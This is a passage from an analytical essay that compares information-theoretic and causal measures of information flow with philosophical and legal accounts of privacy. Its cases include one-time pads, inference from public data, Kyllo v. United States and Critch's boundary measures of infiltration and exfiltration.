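Ay shows why this is needed with a target Z that copies Y and ignores X. If X and Y agree 90 per cent of the time, and each value is equally common, the ordinary mutual information of X and Z is 0.53 bits, because X is evidence about Y, just as Byron's record was evidence about Ada's. As the agreement approaches 100 per cent, the mutual information approaches 1 bit, the most that Z can contain. Ay's method puts both values of X into one group, so the flow from X is 0 and the flow from Y is 1 bit. In the example of the switch and the lamp, his measure gives the figures in the right-hand column, reaching 1 bit when the switch has full control.

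For a one-bit secret, the method has a simple consequence. If all the other inputs L are listed, the values 0 and 1 fall into separate groups exactly when the secret can change the observation at some setting of L. That is the definition of causal flow. So

I(S → O) = I(S; O) if there is causal flow, and 0 if there isn't.

This comes close to McLean's view that a breach of security needs both a statistical and a causal dependency.

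### Scores for five cases

The scores below are calculated from the measures' definitions and don't come from any of the papers. In every row, the secret is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. For transfer entropy, the target's past is whatever the observer had already perceived. The last two columns show what the measures might be expected to track.

| Case | Mutual information | Transfer entropy | Ay and Polani's flow | Ay's 2020 measure | Causal flow? | Bits learned |
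|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time pad, key unknown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| One-time pad, key fixed and known | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| Silence on a reliable line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| Common cause (Ann's and Bob's cards) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no | 1 |
| Redundant message (the broadcast after the cook's report) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | 0 |

With a one-time pad whose key is unknown, the order doesn't correlate with the transmission, and changing the order doesn't change the transmission's distribution, so the first three measures are 0. Ay's 2020 measure is sensitive to the transmission's use of the order, but here it equals their mutual information, which is also 0.

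When the one-time pad's key is fixed and known, each order produces a different transmission, so every measure gives 1 bit. If the key is random but the spy already has it, the versions of the measures that condition on the key or set it also give 1 bit.

In the silence case, the observation is a copy of the secret, so every measure gives 1 bit. If the line is dead one day in ten, all four scores fall to 0.76 bits, which is the staff's average gain.

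In the common-cause case, mutual information and transfer entropy are both 1, because Ann can infer Bob's card from her own and had seen nothing relevant before she opened her envelope. The two causal measures are 0 because Bob's card had no effect on what she saw. Transfer entropy would also be 0 if the analyst conditioned on the outcome of the shuffle.

In the redundant message case, the broadcast matches the order, so its mutual information with the order is 1 bit. The transfer entropy is 0 because the spy had already heard the order from the cook. Ay and Polani's flow is 1 bit, and it stays at 1 bit if someone also sets the cook's report, because forcing the cook to say "stay" would leave the order as uncertain as before, whereas hearing a reliable report settles what the order is. Ay's 2020 measure also gives 1 bit, because the broadcast uses the order.

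In every row, transfer entropy matches what the observer learns, because conditioning on everything the observer has perceived turns it into a formula for average knowledge gain. The match depends on the analyst knowing what the observer knew. If the analyst had not known about the cook, the last score would be 1.

Ay and Polani's measure doesn't detect the causal flow in the first row because it tracks distributional effect. Setting the key as well as the order would reveal a flow of 1 bit from the order, but setting the order would likewise reveal a flow of 1 bit from the key. James and colleagues conjectured that the measure shares the faults of transfer entropy, and it does count a single bit twice here. This matters less for a causal measure, because the two numbers describe separate experiments and needn't add up to the information in the transmission.

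Mutual information does not consistently measure either causal influence or learning across the cases in the table. It is positive for Bob's card, which had no effect on Ann's, and for a broadcast that taught the spy nothing. It does measure learning for an observer who starts with only the prior probabilities.

The table shows no difference between the two causal measures, but a small change to the card game does. Suppose a referee checks the envelopes after the shuffle. If the cards are the same colour, then one time in a million he swaps Ann's for one of the other colour. The cards always differ unless someone tampers with them, so he never swaps a card in ordinary play. Yet Bob's card can now affect what Ann sees. Ay's 2020 measure rises from 0 to 1 bit, while Ay and Polani's flow remains practically zero. So even when there is both a causal and a statistical dependency, the cause may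 not account for the correlation. Ay and Polani's measure is the better guide to the size of an effect.

Even so, the number of bits depends on how common each value of the secret is. If the order to leave comes on one day in a thousand, a perfectly reliable signal scores only 0.011 bits on all four measures, although the staff's lives may depend on it.

### Following one message through a network

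All of these measures need a source and a target chosen beforehand. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, wanted to follow a particular message, M, through a network. For instance, a neuroscientist might want to know which brain regions handle information about a tool someone is looking at, and in what order. Following M requires a rule for deciding whether a given link carries information about M at a given moment.

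They required that if no link carries information about M at some moment, none may carry it later. Three plausible rules fail this test:

| A link carries information about M if its content depends on M… | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| on its own | M ⊕ Z and the key Z travel on separate links |
| on its own, or given one other link | M ⊕ Z₁ ⊕ Z₂, Z₁ and Z₂ travel on three links |
| on its own, or given all the other links | M ⊕ Z travels on two links, and Z on others |

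In each counterexample, the rule detects no information about M on any link, but the receiver then recovers M by combining the links. The third rule fails because of redundancy, since the other links together already contain a copy of whatever is on the link being measured.

Venkatesh and colleagues settled on a definition that allows any selection of other links. A link E carries information about M if, for some set of other links at the same moment (possibly none),

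I(M; content of E | contents of those links) > 0.

A component's memory counts as a link from the component to itself, so a stored key is included. They prove that whenever a component's output depends on M, an unbroken path of links carrying information about M runs from a point where M entered the network to that component.

Oddly, the link with the key also carries information about M under this definition, even though nobody used M to make the key. Venkatesh and colleagues call the component that sends such a key an *orphan*, because information about M leaves it without having entered. They accept this result because they chose to rely only on observation, and M ⊕ Z and Z have the same statistical relationship to M. For the same reason, the spy with the tape and the key couldn't tell which of the two bits depended on the order.

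By this definition, the observer's link carries information about the secret in all five cases in the table. Ann's envelope is included because the definition treats any component whose initial output correlates with the message as a point where the message enters. The definition therefore can't distinguish causal information flow from an observer's knowledge gain. It would be useful to a ministry that wanted to know which of its lines to guard, since those lines would include the courier who carries only keys.

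## Is a person wronged by the flow or by what is learned?

Each of these four people might have violated someone's privacy. An eavesdropper taps a phone line and listens to an encrypted call that she can't decode. A thief takes a diary and never opens it. A detective works out from a man's behavior in public that the man is ill. A woman publishes her DNA test results, which show what her identical twin has inherited.

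| Case | Causal flow to the observer | Knowledge gain |
|---|---|---|
| Undecoded call | yes | no |
| Unread diary | no | no |
| Illness inferred from behaviour | yes | yes |
| Twin's DNA test | no | yes |

If causal flow wrongs people, the eavesdropper and the detective have both done something wrong. If knowledge gain wrongs them, the detective has, and so has anyone who reads the twin's result. The first view also implies that the phone company wrongs callers, since it receives the same encrypted signal as the eavesdropper, but callers have no complaint against it. Both views imply that the thief did not wrong the diary's owner, who clearly has a complaint. Both also imply that the detective did something wrong, although people notice this kind of thing about each other all the time.

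### Losing privacy and having a right to it violated

*Access accounts* of privacy hold that people lose privacy only when someone else accesses their information. Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, defends this view with a story in which he leaves his diary in a coffee shop, comes back half an hour later and finds it on a stranger's table. The stranger says she saw him forget it and has kept it shut. He had no control over the diary for half an hour, but it seems right that he lost no privacy.

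Macnish applies the same reasoning to the American and British intelligence agencies NSA and GCHQ. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that they were collecting internet and phone data in bulk, most of which nobody read. According to Macnish, the agencies invaded people's privacy only when an analyst looked at the data. He still thinks the collection was harmful, perhaps more harmful than some actual invasions of privacy, because it left people vulnerable and made a later invasion more likely. In *Mass Surveillance*, he argues that surveillance by automated systems involves no significant loss of privacy either.

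Some philosophers, including Martijn Blaauw and Don Fallis, understand privacy as other people's lack of knowledge. On this view, as Munch describes it in *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy but might have violated your right to privacy*, you have privacy about a fact with regard to another person just when that person doesn't know or rationally believe it. This is close to the absence of knowledge gain, except that only true beliefs count against privacy.

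Munch describes two cases that challenge the epistemic account. In one, a man hides a camera in someone's house but never looks at the footage. In the other, a woman reads an acquaintance's diary but reasons so badly that she forms only false beliefs. (Her probabilities have changed, so her case does count as knowledge gain under the broader definition used here.) On the epistemic account, neither victim has lost any privacy, but both intruders seem to have violated a right to privacy.

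Munch's solution is to separate privacy from the right to it. Privacy is a condition that depends on what others know, whereas the right restricts what others may do. He quotes Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote in *The Right to Privacy* (1975) that you can violate a man's right to privacy by looking at or listening to him, but not "by simply knowing something about him".

The man with the camera therefore violates a right without reducing anyone's privacy. People can also lose privacy without being wronged. If you show a friend a personal letter, you lose some privacy, in Macnish's view, but gain intimacy, and your friend has done nothing wrong.

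### Why it can be wrong to collect what nobody reads

Thomson thought that the right to privacy was a cluster of other rights, mainly rights over property and over one's own person. This easily explains why stealing the diary was wrong, since the thief took something that wasn't his. But if he had taken an umbrella of the same value, the owner would probably have minded less. Stealing a diary seems to involve a further wrong related to what is written in it, even if the thief never reads it.

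Munch considers two ways of explaining this further wrong. Björn Lundgren proposed in 2021 that the right to privacy includes a right against others putting one's privacy at substantial risk. Munch objects that the risk may be negligible. The woman who misread the diary might reason so poorly that she had almost no chance of learning anything true, and she would still have violated its owner's right.

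Carissa Véliz argues that the right to privacy protects against possible intrusions as well as actual ones. On her account, someone violates the right by securing a position from which he can invade another person's privacy, if he intends to do so now, later or in some other circumstances. The hidden camera fits this description, but so does a case that Munch adapts from Thomson, in which a woman buys an X-ray device to spy on her neighbour through the wall but never uses it. Munch agrees with Thomson that the violation begins only when someone points the device at the house.

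He himself proposes that every act that violates the right to privacy is part of an *inquiry*, meaning that the person wants the answer to some question and takes steps towards finding it. Installing the camera gathers evidence, so it is part of an inquiry even if the man never finishes it, whereas buying the X-ray device only gives the woman the means to start one. The NSA's data collection was also part of an inquiry, because it was already a step towards finding things out.

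Andrei Marmor described an awkward case for this proposal. Bob plays with a new X-ray machine, points it at what he takes to be a bare wall, and sees into Mary's house. He wasn't trying to find anything out, but Marmor thinks he inadvertently violated her right. Munch responds by widening his account to cover steps that *could* form part of an inquiry, much as criminal law covers negligent as well as intentional killing.

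Suppose the eavesdropper intercepts a call encrypted with a one-time pad, and the callers have destroyed both copies of the key. Nobody will ever learn anything from the encrypted call, so on Lundgren's account the callers have no complaint about risk. Véliz's account also has trouble supporting a complaint, since the eavesdropper isn't in a position to learn what they said. On Munch's account she may still have violated their right, because she took steps to find out. That answer seems better, although one might prefer to describe what she did as an attempted violation.

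Munch's widened account doesn't explain why the phone company is innocent, because receiving a signal could also be part of an inquiry. But he offers only a necessary condition for a violation and leaves room for other moral considerations. The obvious one here is that the callers asked the company to carry the signal.

The distinction also applies to the list of informants that a spy recorded in 2026 and decrypted in 2035. If the informants had a right to privacy against the spy, he could have violated it in 2026, nine years before they lost any privacy.

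### Does losing control matter?

*Control accounts* hold that privacy is some kind of control over one's information. Julie Inness, whose version Macnish discusses, argues that access accounts mistake real violations for threatened ones. Suppose a peeping Tom looks through her bedroom window, but she hides under the bed before he sees her. Inness thinks he has already invaded her privacy by forcing her to hide. Macnish replies that the man has intruded on a private space but has only threatened her informational privacy.

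Lundgren (2020), in *A Dilemma for Privacy as Control*, combines two older objections to control accounts of privacy. If you freely tell a friend everything about yourself, you exercise control throughout but seem to end up with less privacy. If you leave your diary in a café, you lose control but seem to lose no privacy as long as nobody reads it. Lundgren argues that a control account can answer either objection but not both.

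In *A Defense of Privacy as Control*, Menges (2020) replies that the objections assume the wrong kind of control. He borrows John Locke's example of a man who stays in a room to be with someone he likes, unaware that the door is locked. The man couldn't have left, but he stays because he wants to. Menges calls this kind of control *source control*. On his account, you have privacy about a piece of information if and only if you are the right kind of source of its flow to others, if it flows to them at all.

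The diary in the café is then no problem. As long as nobody reads it, nothing has flowed, and the owner can still be the one who tells people what it says. Menges also denies that people always lose privacy by telling others about themselves. His example is the philosopher Peter Railton, who spoke about his depression in a public lecture. Menges finds it plausible that Railton shared private information with his audience without diminishing his privacy.

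Menges admits that he doesn't know exactly what makes someone the right kind of source. For illustration, he supposes that the flow must come from the person's desire for it and a further desire to have that desire. He then imagines a couple who want to broadcast their intimate life and forget to turn on the camera, but a software fault exposes them anyway. The information reaches the people they meant it to reach, but not because of their desires, so on this version they have lost privacy. The couple resemble Goldman's kidnapped man, who ended up where he had intended to go, but not because he intended it.

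When Menges writes that information flows, he means that it reaches someone who learns it, which is much narrower than causal flow. On his account, no one loses privacy in the cases of the undecoded call and the unread diary, but someone does in the cases of the detective and the twin's test. Access accounts based on knowledge imply the same verdict in all four cases. The two kinds of account differ mainly over people like Railton, who choose to tell others about themselves.

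In *An Indirect Argument for the Access Theory of Privacy*, Mainz (2021) argues that a control account can avoid the standard counterexamples by adopting what he calls negative control, but that it then becomes an access account. He accepts that source control may escape this result, but rejects source control on other grounds.

Even so, Menges identifies a difference that knowledge gain doesn't capture. An observer may end up with the same probabilities after a confession as after a burglary, but the person has a complaint only about the burglary. In *The right to privacy and the deep self*, Menges (2024) accordingly describes the right to privacy as a right that others not make our personal information flow unless the flow expresses our deep self and doesn't conflict with it.

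### Inferring what someone meant to keep private

Holder (2020) defines an inference as information that one can reasonably predict from existing data, and gives the well-known example of the American retailer Target, which concluded from data about a girl that she was pregnant. Target could also estimate a customer's due date, so that it could send her coupons when she was about to start buying new things.

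Thomson's view suggests that the company did not violate her privacy by drawing a conclusion. Thomson held that people who leave a picture where others can hardly avoid seeing it have waived their right to keep it private, even if they did so by accident. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, point out that the same reasoning would seem to cover whatever one can infer from the picture.

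Rumbold and Wilson reject both steps. They argue that you can only waive a right intentionally. If your neighbours are having a personal argument so loudly that you can't help hearing it, you have no duty to block it out, but you should still avoid listening closely or repeating what you hear. They think the same applies to facts that people didn't realise they were revealing. In their main example, a famous actress called Annabel posts her DNA online to encourage people to donate theirs for research. She doesn't know that a specialist can tell from it that she has a rare genetic disorder. A researcher called Brian works out from the data that she has the disorder and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson conclude that he has violated her right to privacy, even though she published the data herself.

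They accept that their view has a surprising consequence. If Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and deduced her illness from her stories, he would infringe her right by making the effort, even if he told nobody. They limit the consequence in several ways:

- Some inferences are unavoidable. If a friend claims to have spent the summer training as a chef, one taste of his cooking may be enough to show that he didn't.
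- The duty applies only to information that one has reason to think was private and that the person would have wanted to keep private. Brian could freely publish Annabel's eye colour.
- It doesn't cover judgements of character, because whether someone is wise or honest isn't a private fact that the person holds and can choose to disclose.
- An infringement can be justified. If you work out that your sister has lost her job, it may be right to tell the family so that they can support her. A police detective may likewise be justified in inferring facts about a suspect.

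Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the opposite view, the *Inference Principle*, which holds that anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In his example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Smith doesn't know that people need dialysis only when their kidneys don't work. Tom does, and infers that Smith's kidneys don't work. Mainz thinks it clear that Tom has violated no right, whether or not Smith wanted him to know, though Smith may still have less privacy than before. Mainz suggests that if Tom had asked about the dialysis to exploit Smith's ignorance, he might have obtained the information by deception, in which case the principle wouldn't apply.

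One of Mainz's arguments follows Robert Nozick's theory of property, which says that a distribution is just if it arose from a just one by just steps. Similarly, if Tom acquired each premise legitimately, it is hard to see how his conclusion could be illegitimate. Another argument is that if inferring something could violate a right, merely having certain thoughts could too.

The argument modelled on Nozick assumes that the final step is always innocent, which Rumbold and Wilson deny. The argument about thoughts is stronger. Tom plausibly does nothing wrong by thinking through what Smith told him, and it would be odd to ask a doctor to set aside medical knowledge in conversation. But the argument doesn't excuse Brian, who did more than think. It is also a weaker defence of someone who builds a system to make such inferences about millions of people, because building and running the system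 are actions.

### Does it matter if the evidence is only statistical?

Mainz also applies his principle to a data scientist, Tim, whose neighbour Jones often tells him about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public data and discovers that owners of this kind of truck are very likely to vote Republican. Jones wants to keep his vote private and doesn't know that someone could infer it from his truck.

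Jones's vote presumably has no effect on the truck he drives. If he secretly changed parties, he would still be driving it, and Tim would still predict that he votes Republican. If Tim had used an X-ray device to read the ballot in its envelope, he would have seen the change. So in this case, the familiar difference between looking at something and inferring it from statistics is whether the evidence has causal flow.

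Suppose that Tim's X-ray device is right only 85 per cent of the time, the same as his model. Someone who wanted to harass Republicans would find the two equally useful, and Jones would have the same reason to fear either. If privacy rights exist to protect people from such consequences, it is hard to see why the causal difference should mean that only the X-ray could violate Jones's right. The X-ray is objectionable for other reasons too, such as interfering with a secret ballot, but one could say the same of some statistical methods.

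Some cases suggest instead that the causal flow matters. Watching a man in his bathroom through a blurry camera seems worse than using an equally reliable algorithm to predict what he is doing there. But this may have more to do with images than with causal flow. The man would probably also feel exposed if someone published a lifelike picture generated from the prediction.

These methods can be accurate. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues tested how well language models could infer attributes such as age, income, occupation and place of residence from the comments of 520 real Reddit profiles. For instance, a commenter who complained about waiting to make a "hook turn" probably lived in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre. The best model, GPT-4, got about 85 per cent of attributes right with its first guess and about 95 per cent within three guesses. The researchers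 estimated that this cost about a hundredth as much as human labour.

Human annotators, who could use a search engine, inferred the answers that the study treated as correct, so it measured agreement with careful readers, not with verified facts. It also covered only attributes for which the comments contained clues. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and the low cost matters as much as the accuracy. Rumbold and Wilson's duty not to pry was easy to take for granted when prying took rare skill at inference.

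Many of these clues involve causal flow, since living in Melbourne causes people to write about hook turns, but others resemble the truck. Someone who reads the model's answer often can't tell which kind of evidence the model relied on, and neither can the person the answer describes.

### Whose secret is a shared gene?

Munch and Mainz discuss a version of the fourth case in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*. Peter orders a genetic test, learns that he is predisposed to a heart disease, and posts the news on social media. His identical twin, Carl, phones him in a rage. Carl had taken a similar test years before and kept quiet about it, partly because he felt the information wasn't his alone to share.

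Both brothers appeal to the right to privacy. Peter claims the power to share facts about himself, and Carl claims that others shouldn't get at facts about him without his permission. As Carl's genes didn't affect Peter's result, a test based on causal flow would dismiss his complaint immediately. But his complaint at least makes sense, and it depends entirely on what people can now learn about him. (His predisposition is a secret about him but not, in McSherry's terms, a secret from him.)

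Munch and Mainz leave open which brother is right. They argue that even if Carl is, his case is special, and that sharing facts about oneself doesn't generally violate other people's right to privacy. One reason they give is that a right should depend on facts that the people who must respect it could in principle find out. Otherwise, people acting in good faith can't avoid doing wrong. Someone who posts a photograph of a car can hardly know that it may help train a model, or what the model will one day infer from it about other drivers.

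This reason has little force in Peter's case, because he knew he had an identical twin and could have guessed what the result would mean for his twin. He could have told only his family and his doctor. That would have been considerate, but it is harder to say that he owed it to Carl, since a duty of silence would have stopped him from discussing his own health in public. The people who read his post can't help drawing the conclusion about Carl, but on Rumbold and Wilson's view they should still think carefully before passing it on.

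### Judging a flow by the norms of its setting

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* starts from the fact that people usually want to share their information with some people but not others. A patient wants her doctor, but not her employer, to know about her illness. According to Nissenbaum, each social setting has norms for the appropriate flow of personal information, and a flow violates privacy if it breaks them. As Rumbold and Wilson summarise the theory, the norms depend on the type of information, on the roles of its subject, sender and recipient, and on the conditions under which the sender passes it on.

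This explains the difference between the phone company and the eavesdropper. They receive the same signal and learn equally little, but only the company's role entitles it to receive the signal. It also explains why Railton's audience did nothing wrong by listening, whereas someone who had read his medical records would have done wrong.

Rumbold and Wilson use a real dispute to show how people can misjudge these norms. In 2014 the charity Samaritans, which runs a suicide-prevention helpline in the UK and Ireland, launched an app called Radar, which alerted users when someone they followed on Twitter posted messages that suggested distress. The charity said privacy wasn't an issue because the tweets were public. Many people disagreed, and Samaritans withdrew the app permanently after nine days. Rumbold and Wilson think the charity wrongly assumed that the norms no longer applied once people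 had posted in public.

The theory works best for a message channel, with a sender, a recipient and something that passes between them. It is harder to apply to inferences. Nobody sent Tim the information that Jones votes Republican. We can treat Tim as the recipient of new information and ask whether a neighbour should have it, but people have had little time to develop norms about information inferred from a truck.

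Relying on norms can also favour the majority. Rumbold and Wilson raise this problem for their own view, which depends on what others can reasonably expect a person to want. They imagine a married Orthodox Jewish woman whose neighbour circulates a photograph of her with her hair down. In an English village, a neighbour might not know that she considers the picture private. They conclude that a reasonable person has to consider minority norms as well as common ones. A defender of contextual integrity could say the same, but would then need a way to decide which group's norms apply.

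The theory therefore explains why neither causal flow nor knowledge gain is enough for a violation. It helps less with the new cases, where people disagree about the norms themselves.

### How courts have treated inference

Judges have had to decide whether an inference can amount to an intrusion, and their reasons are useful evidence of how people think about privacy after careful argument. (They were also interpreting particular legal texts, so the evidence is indirect.)

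In 1992 federal agents in Oregon pointed a thermal imager at Danny Kyllo's home from the street. Part of the roof and one wall were unusually warm, which suggested that he was growing marijuana under powerful lamps. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that the agents had carried out a search, for which they would ordinarily have needed a warrant. Justice Stevens argued in dissent that the imager had measured only heat on the outside of the house, and that everything the agents concluded about the inside was an inference. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that the measurement was a search even though the agents had to infer what was inside.

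But Scalia also agreed that an inference is not itself a search. The majority objected to the agents measuring the heat with a device that the general public didn't use. Stevens pointed out that a neighbour might notice snow melting faster on one roof than on others. The neighbour would have evidence with the same causal origin and might draw the same conclusion, but nobody would call that a search. The result is closer to Munch's focus on the steps people take than to a test based on flow or knowledge alone.

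In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators obtained 127 days of location records from a suspect's mobile phone companies. The government argued that the records were imprecise, since they showed only which area he was in. The Court, citing *Kyllo*, replied that having to draw inferences from the records didn't remove their protection. It held that obtaining them was a search, even though the companies had collected them in the ordinary course of business. As contextual integrity would suggest, the information's movement from a phone company to the police mattered.

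European data protection law gives extra protection to sensitive data, such as data about health or sexual orientation. In case C-184/20 (2022), the EU Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required certain people in publicly funded posts to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published some of this information online. The declarations could include the name of a spouse or partner. The Court ruled that publishing the name counts as processing sensitive data if readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from it.

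The American cases concerned how the police obtained evidence, while this one concerned a publisher that made an inference possible. The Court didn't require proof that any reader had drawn the inference. It also didn't matter that a name by itself is an ordinary fact. The data's level of protection depended on what readers could learn from them, but the duty fell on the body that published them.

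The ruling has a drawback, because almost any data might reveal something sensitive to someone who knows enough. A draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, leaked in November 2025 and would have limited the extra protection to data that reveal a sensitive fact directly. The Commission left this change out of the proposal it published later that month. Under the narrower rule, a partner's name would probably have lost the extra protection, although readers could have learned just as much from it.

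## Which notion fits the boundary of an agent?

Things that cross a bacterium's membrane can harm it, even though a bacterium has no privacy norms or legal rights. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) tries to define boundaries for living systems in general, using only information theory and causation. Its examples include cell membranes, fences and national borders. Critch works on AI safety and wants AI systems to respect the boundaries of individual people and of humanity as a whole.

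### How Critch measures leaks and intrusions

Critch divides the complete state of the world at each moment into four parts:

- the *viscera* V, which is the system's interior
- the *active boundary* A, the features of the boundary that the interior mainly controls, such as actions
- the *passive boundary* P, the features that the environment mainly controls, such as perceptions
- the *environment* E, which is everything else.

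For a person, V might include thoughts, A the movements of the mouth and hands, and P the light falling on the retinas. The parts needn't be regions of space. In a comment on Scott Garrabrant's *Boundaries vs Frames*, Critch wrote that he also wanted the concept to cover social boundaries, which are often hard to describe in terms of particles.

If a boundary is perfect, the interior affects the outside only through A, and the environment affects the interior only through P. Critch uses two quantities to measure how far a real system departs from this. With a prime marking the next time step, they are

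infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)
exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E).

Infiltration is how much the environment's state helps predict the system's next interior and actions, for someone who already knows V, A and P. Exfiltration is how much the interior's state helps predict what happens outside, for someone who already knows A, P and E. He calculates both measures at every step and combines the results, for example by taking the average or maximum.

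Critch motivates these measures with a causal diagram that has no direct arrows between V and E. But the measures are conditional mutual informations, calculated from a probability distribution over histories of the world, and involve no interventions. Exfiltration is a kind of transfer entropy from the interior to the outside, with the system's actions added to what the observer knows. We should therefore expect it to track what an observer learns, though this observer is unusual in already knowing everything outside the interior.

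The length of a time step affects the scores. If a step lasts a minute, a person can think of a sentence and say it within one step, so ordinary speech counts as exfiltration. Critch doesn't specify how long a step lasts and doesn't think the question is crucial.

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (Lakin, 2023) presents the idea without the mathematics and defines boundary violations as infiltration. When light enters someone's eyes and a signal reaches the brain, the world has affected that person through the boundary. A virus can affect the person in ways they can't control. Lakin associates exfiltration with mind-reading, and its absence with privacy. Other people should learn what someone thinks from that person's words and actions, not directly from the brain.

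### How exfiltration scores six cases

Critch doesn't discuss the following cases, but we can apply his formula to them. In each case the interior contains a secret bit M, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. K is another fair bit, independent of M.

| Case | Exfiltration | Does M affect the outside without going through A? | Can an observer learn M? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M ⊕ K leaks out, and K is already outside | 1 bit | yes | yes, with K |
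| M ⊕ K leaks out, and K is inside | 1 bit | yes | no |
| M ⊕ K leaks out, and K is fresh noise that nothing records | 0 | yes | no |
| An observer reads a twin whose state always matches M | 0 | no | yes |
| The agent reveals M by choosing to stay silent | 0 | no | yes |
| M leaks out, but the environment already contains a copy | 0 | yes | yes |

Exfiltration doesn't match either of the last two columns. In the first three cases, the agent's actions reveal nothing, and M ⊕ K alone carries no information about M. If K is outside, the formula takes it as known, so the leak determines M. If K is inside, the leak provides one bit about the pair (M, K) but none about M alone. If K is fresh noise, nothing in the world's current state helps an observer decode the leak, so the score is 0.

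The last of these scores depends on treating K as random, and Critch's model allows random changes from one step to the next. If the world is deterministic, K must already exist somewhere, and the score rises to 1 bit. Noninterference similarly depended on how the modeller treated the key.

A masked leak can also go undetected even if someone later decodes it. Suppose M ⊕ K leaks, where K is fresh noise that stays in the agent's memory. The agent later publishes K, thinking it is a meaningless random number. The leak scores 0 because K wasn't part of the world's state before the leak, and publishing K scores 0 because it is an action. But anyone who has both M ⊕ K and K can now work out M, which the agent never chose to reveal.

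The silent agent scores 0 for a better reason. Its silence is an action, and someone who knows the action learns nothing more about what happens outside by knowing the interior too. Exfiltration covers only information that gets out other than through the agent's actions. The embassy's staff learned their order from the ministry's silence, but the ministry had arranged this.

The twin and the leaked copy are harder to defend. In both cases the environment contains a bit that matches M from the start, and the observer's record matches M at the end. The two cases therefore have the same distribution over histories, so no measure calculated from that distribution alone can distinguish them. They differ in what would have happened if M and the copy had been different.

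The formula also treats everything outside the agent as a single observer. Suppose a patient's doctor has the diagnosis on file, and an intruder secretly scans the patient and discovers the illness. Under the formula, the scan causes no exfiltration because the environment already contained the diagnosis. The patient would be right to object that the intruder didn't know about the illness before the scan.

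The twin's score also depends on where we draw the boundary. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (Zarncke, 2025) describes a program that looks for agents in unlabelled data by testing whether groups of variables have an approximate boundary. The program grouped solar panels that all responded to sunlight in the same way into a single agent. If we likewise treat the agent and its twin as one system, the twin's state belongs to V, and reading it directly scores 1 bit instead of 0. Critch mentions functional decision theory, a theory of rational choice in which an agent treats every part of the world that runs its function as part of itself. This seems odd for human twins but less so for two copies of a program.

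### Which histories should count?

Both measures require a probability distribution over complete histories of the world. One reader on LessWrong, the forum where Critch published his post, objected that it is often unclear which distribution to use. Their example was a glider in Lenia, a continuous relative of the cellular automata described earlier. If we consider only histories in which a glider crosses an empty world, so little can vary that many arbitrary ways of dividing up the world score close to zero. To capture what makes a glider robust, we also need histories in which it meets obstacles and survives, but then someone has to decide which obstacles to include and how likely they are.

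The leak of M when the environment already has a copy shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose the copy doesn't always match the original:

| How often the copy matches M | Exfiltration from the leak | Exfiltration from reading the copy |
|---|---|---|
| always | 0 | 0 |
| 99% of the time | 0.08 bits | 0 |
| 90% of the time | 0.47 bits | 0 |
| half the time | 1 bit | 0 |

The same physical leak can measure anywhere from 0 to 1 bit, depending on how accurately the environment already copies the secret. If that copy is even occasionally wrong, the formula can distinguish the two cases, but an analyst who looks only at ordinary histories may never see an error.

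The reader therefore suggested starting from a causal model of the mechanisms in the world and testing boundaries with interventions. The model would also show which histories could realistically occur. Researchers at DeepMind (2022) had proposed a related way to find agents, which they define as systems that adapt their behaviour when the effects of their actions change. A rock that blocks a pipe may look as if it has a goal, but it won't adapt if someone widens the pipe. The reader also guessed that we would need different measures for informational and causal separation.

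We could build the causal measure by using Ay and Polani's interventions in Critch's formula. We would set A, P and E from outside, choose the interior's state at random, and measure how much information about that state reaches the passive boundary and the environment. The first five scores in the table of cases would stay the same, but the score for the leak that duplicates a copy would rise from 0 to 1 bit. To detect the leak masked with fresh noise, we would need to compare two runs with the same noise.

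In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) report experiments of this general kind on cellular automata. They pick out a group of cells as the agent, flip one cell inside it, and count how often cells outside differ from their states in an otherwise identical run without the flip. They also flip a cell outside and count the differences inside. To measure how long a change persists inside the agent, they repeat the experiment while resetting the environment to its undisturbed state at every step, so that the change can't leave and come back. Resetting the active boundary in the same way would isolate leaks that bypass the agent's actions.

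Such experiments are easy to run on a computer, but nobody can set a person's thoughts at random while holding the rest of the world fixed. An analyst who can only watch might use the method in *Causal blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020), which constructs a boundary from data by grouping together histories that lead to the same predictions. *Causal blankets* proves that any process divided into two parts has such a boundary, but warns that if the analyst observes only part of the system, the boundary doesn't reliably show what would happen under an intervention.

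### Can a Markov blanket follow a moving agent?

Critch calls his boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket". A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables whose values, once known, make the variables inside it independent of those outside. The term comes from Judea Pearl's work on probabilistic models, and the neuroscientist Karl Friston later used it to describe the boundaries of organisms. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg et al., 2022) argues that researchers have confused a tool for making inferences with a physical boundary between an agent and its environment.

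Friston's version usually applies to a single moment, and Rosas and colleagues point out that a same-moment blanket rules out old memories that match facts about the world unless the blanket also reflects them. Suppose a woman remembers a friend's phone number, which is also in the friend's diary. Nothing on her skin or in her senses reflects the number now, so her interior and the environment are correlated even when we know the state of her boundary. Critch's measures compare one step with the next, so her memory doesn't count as a crossing. For the same reason, a twin's mere existence scores 0 on exfiltration, but it would violate a same-moment blanket by 1 bit.

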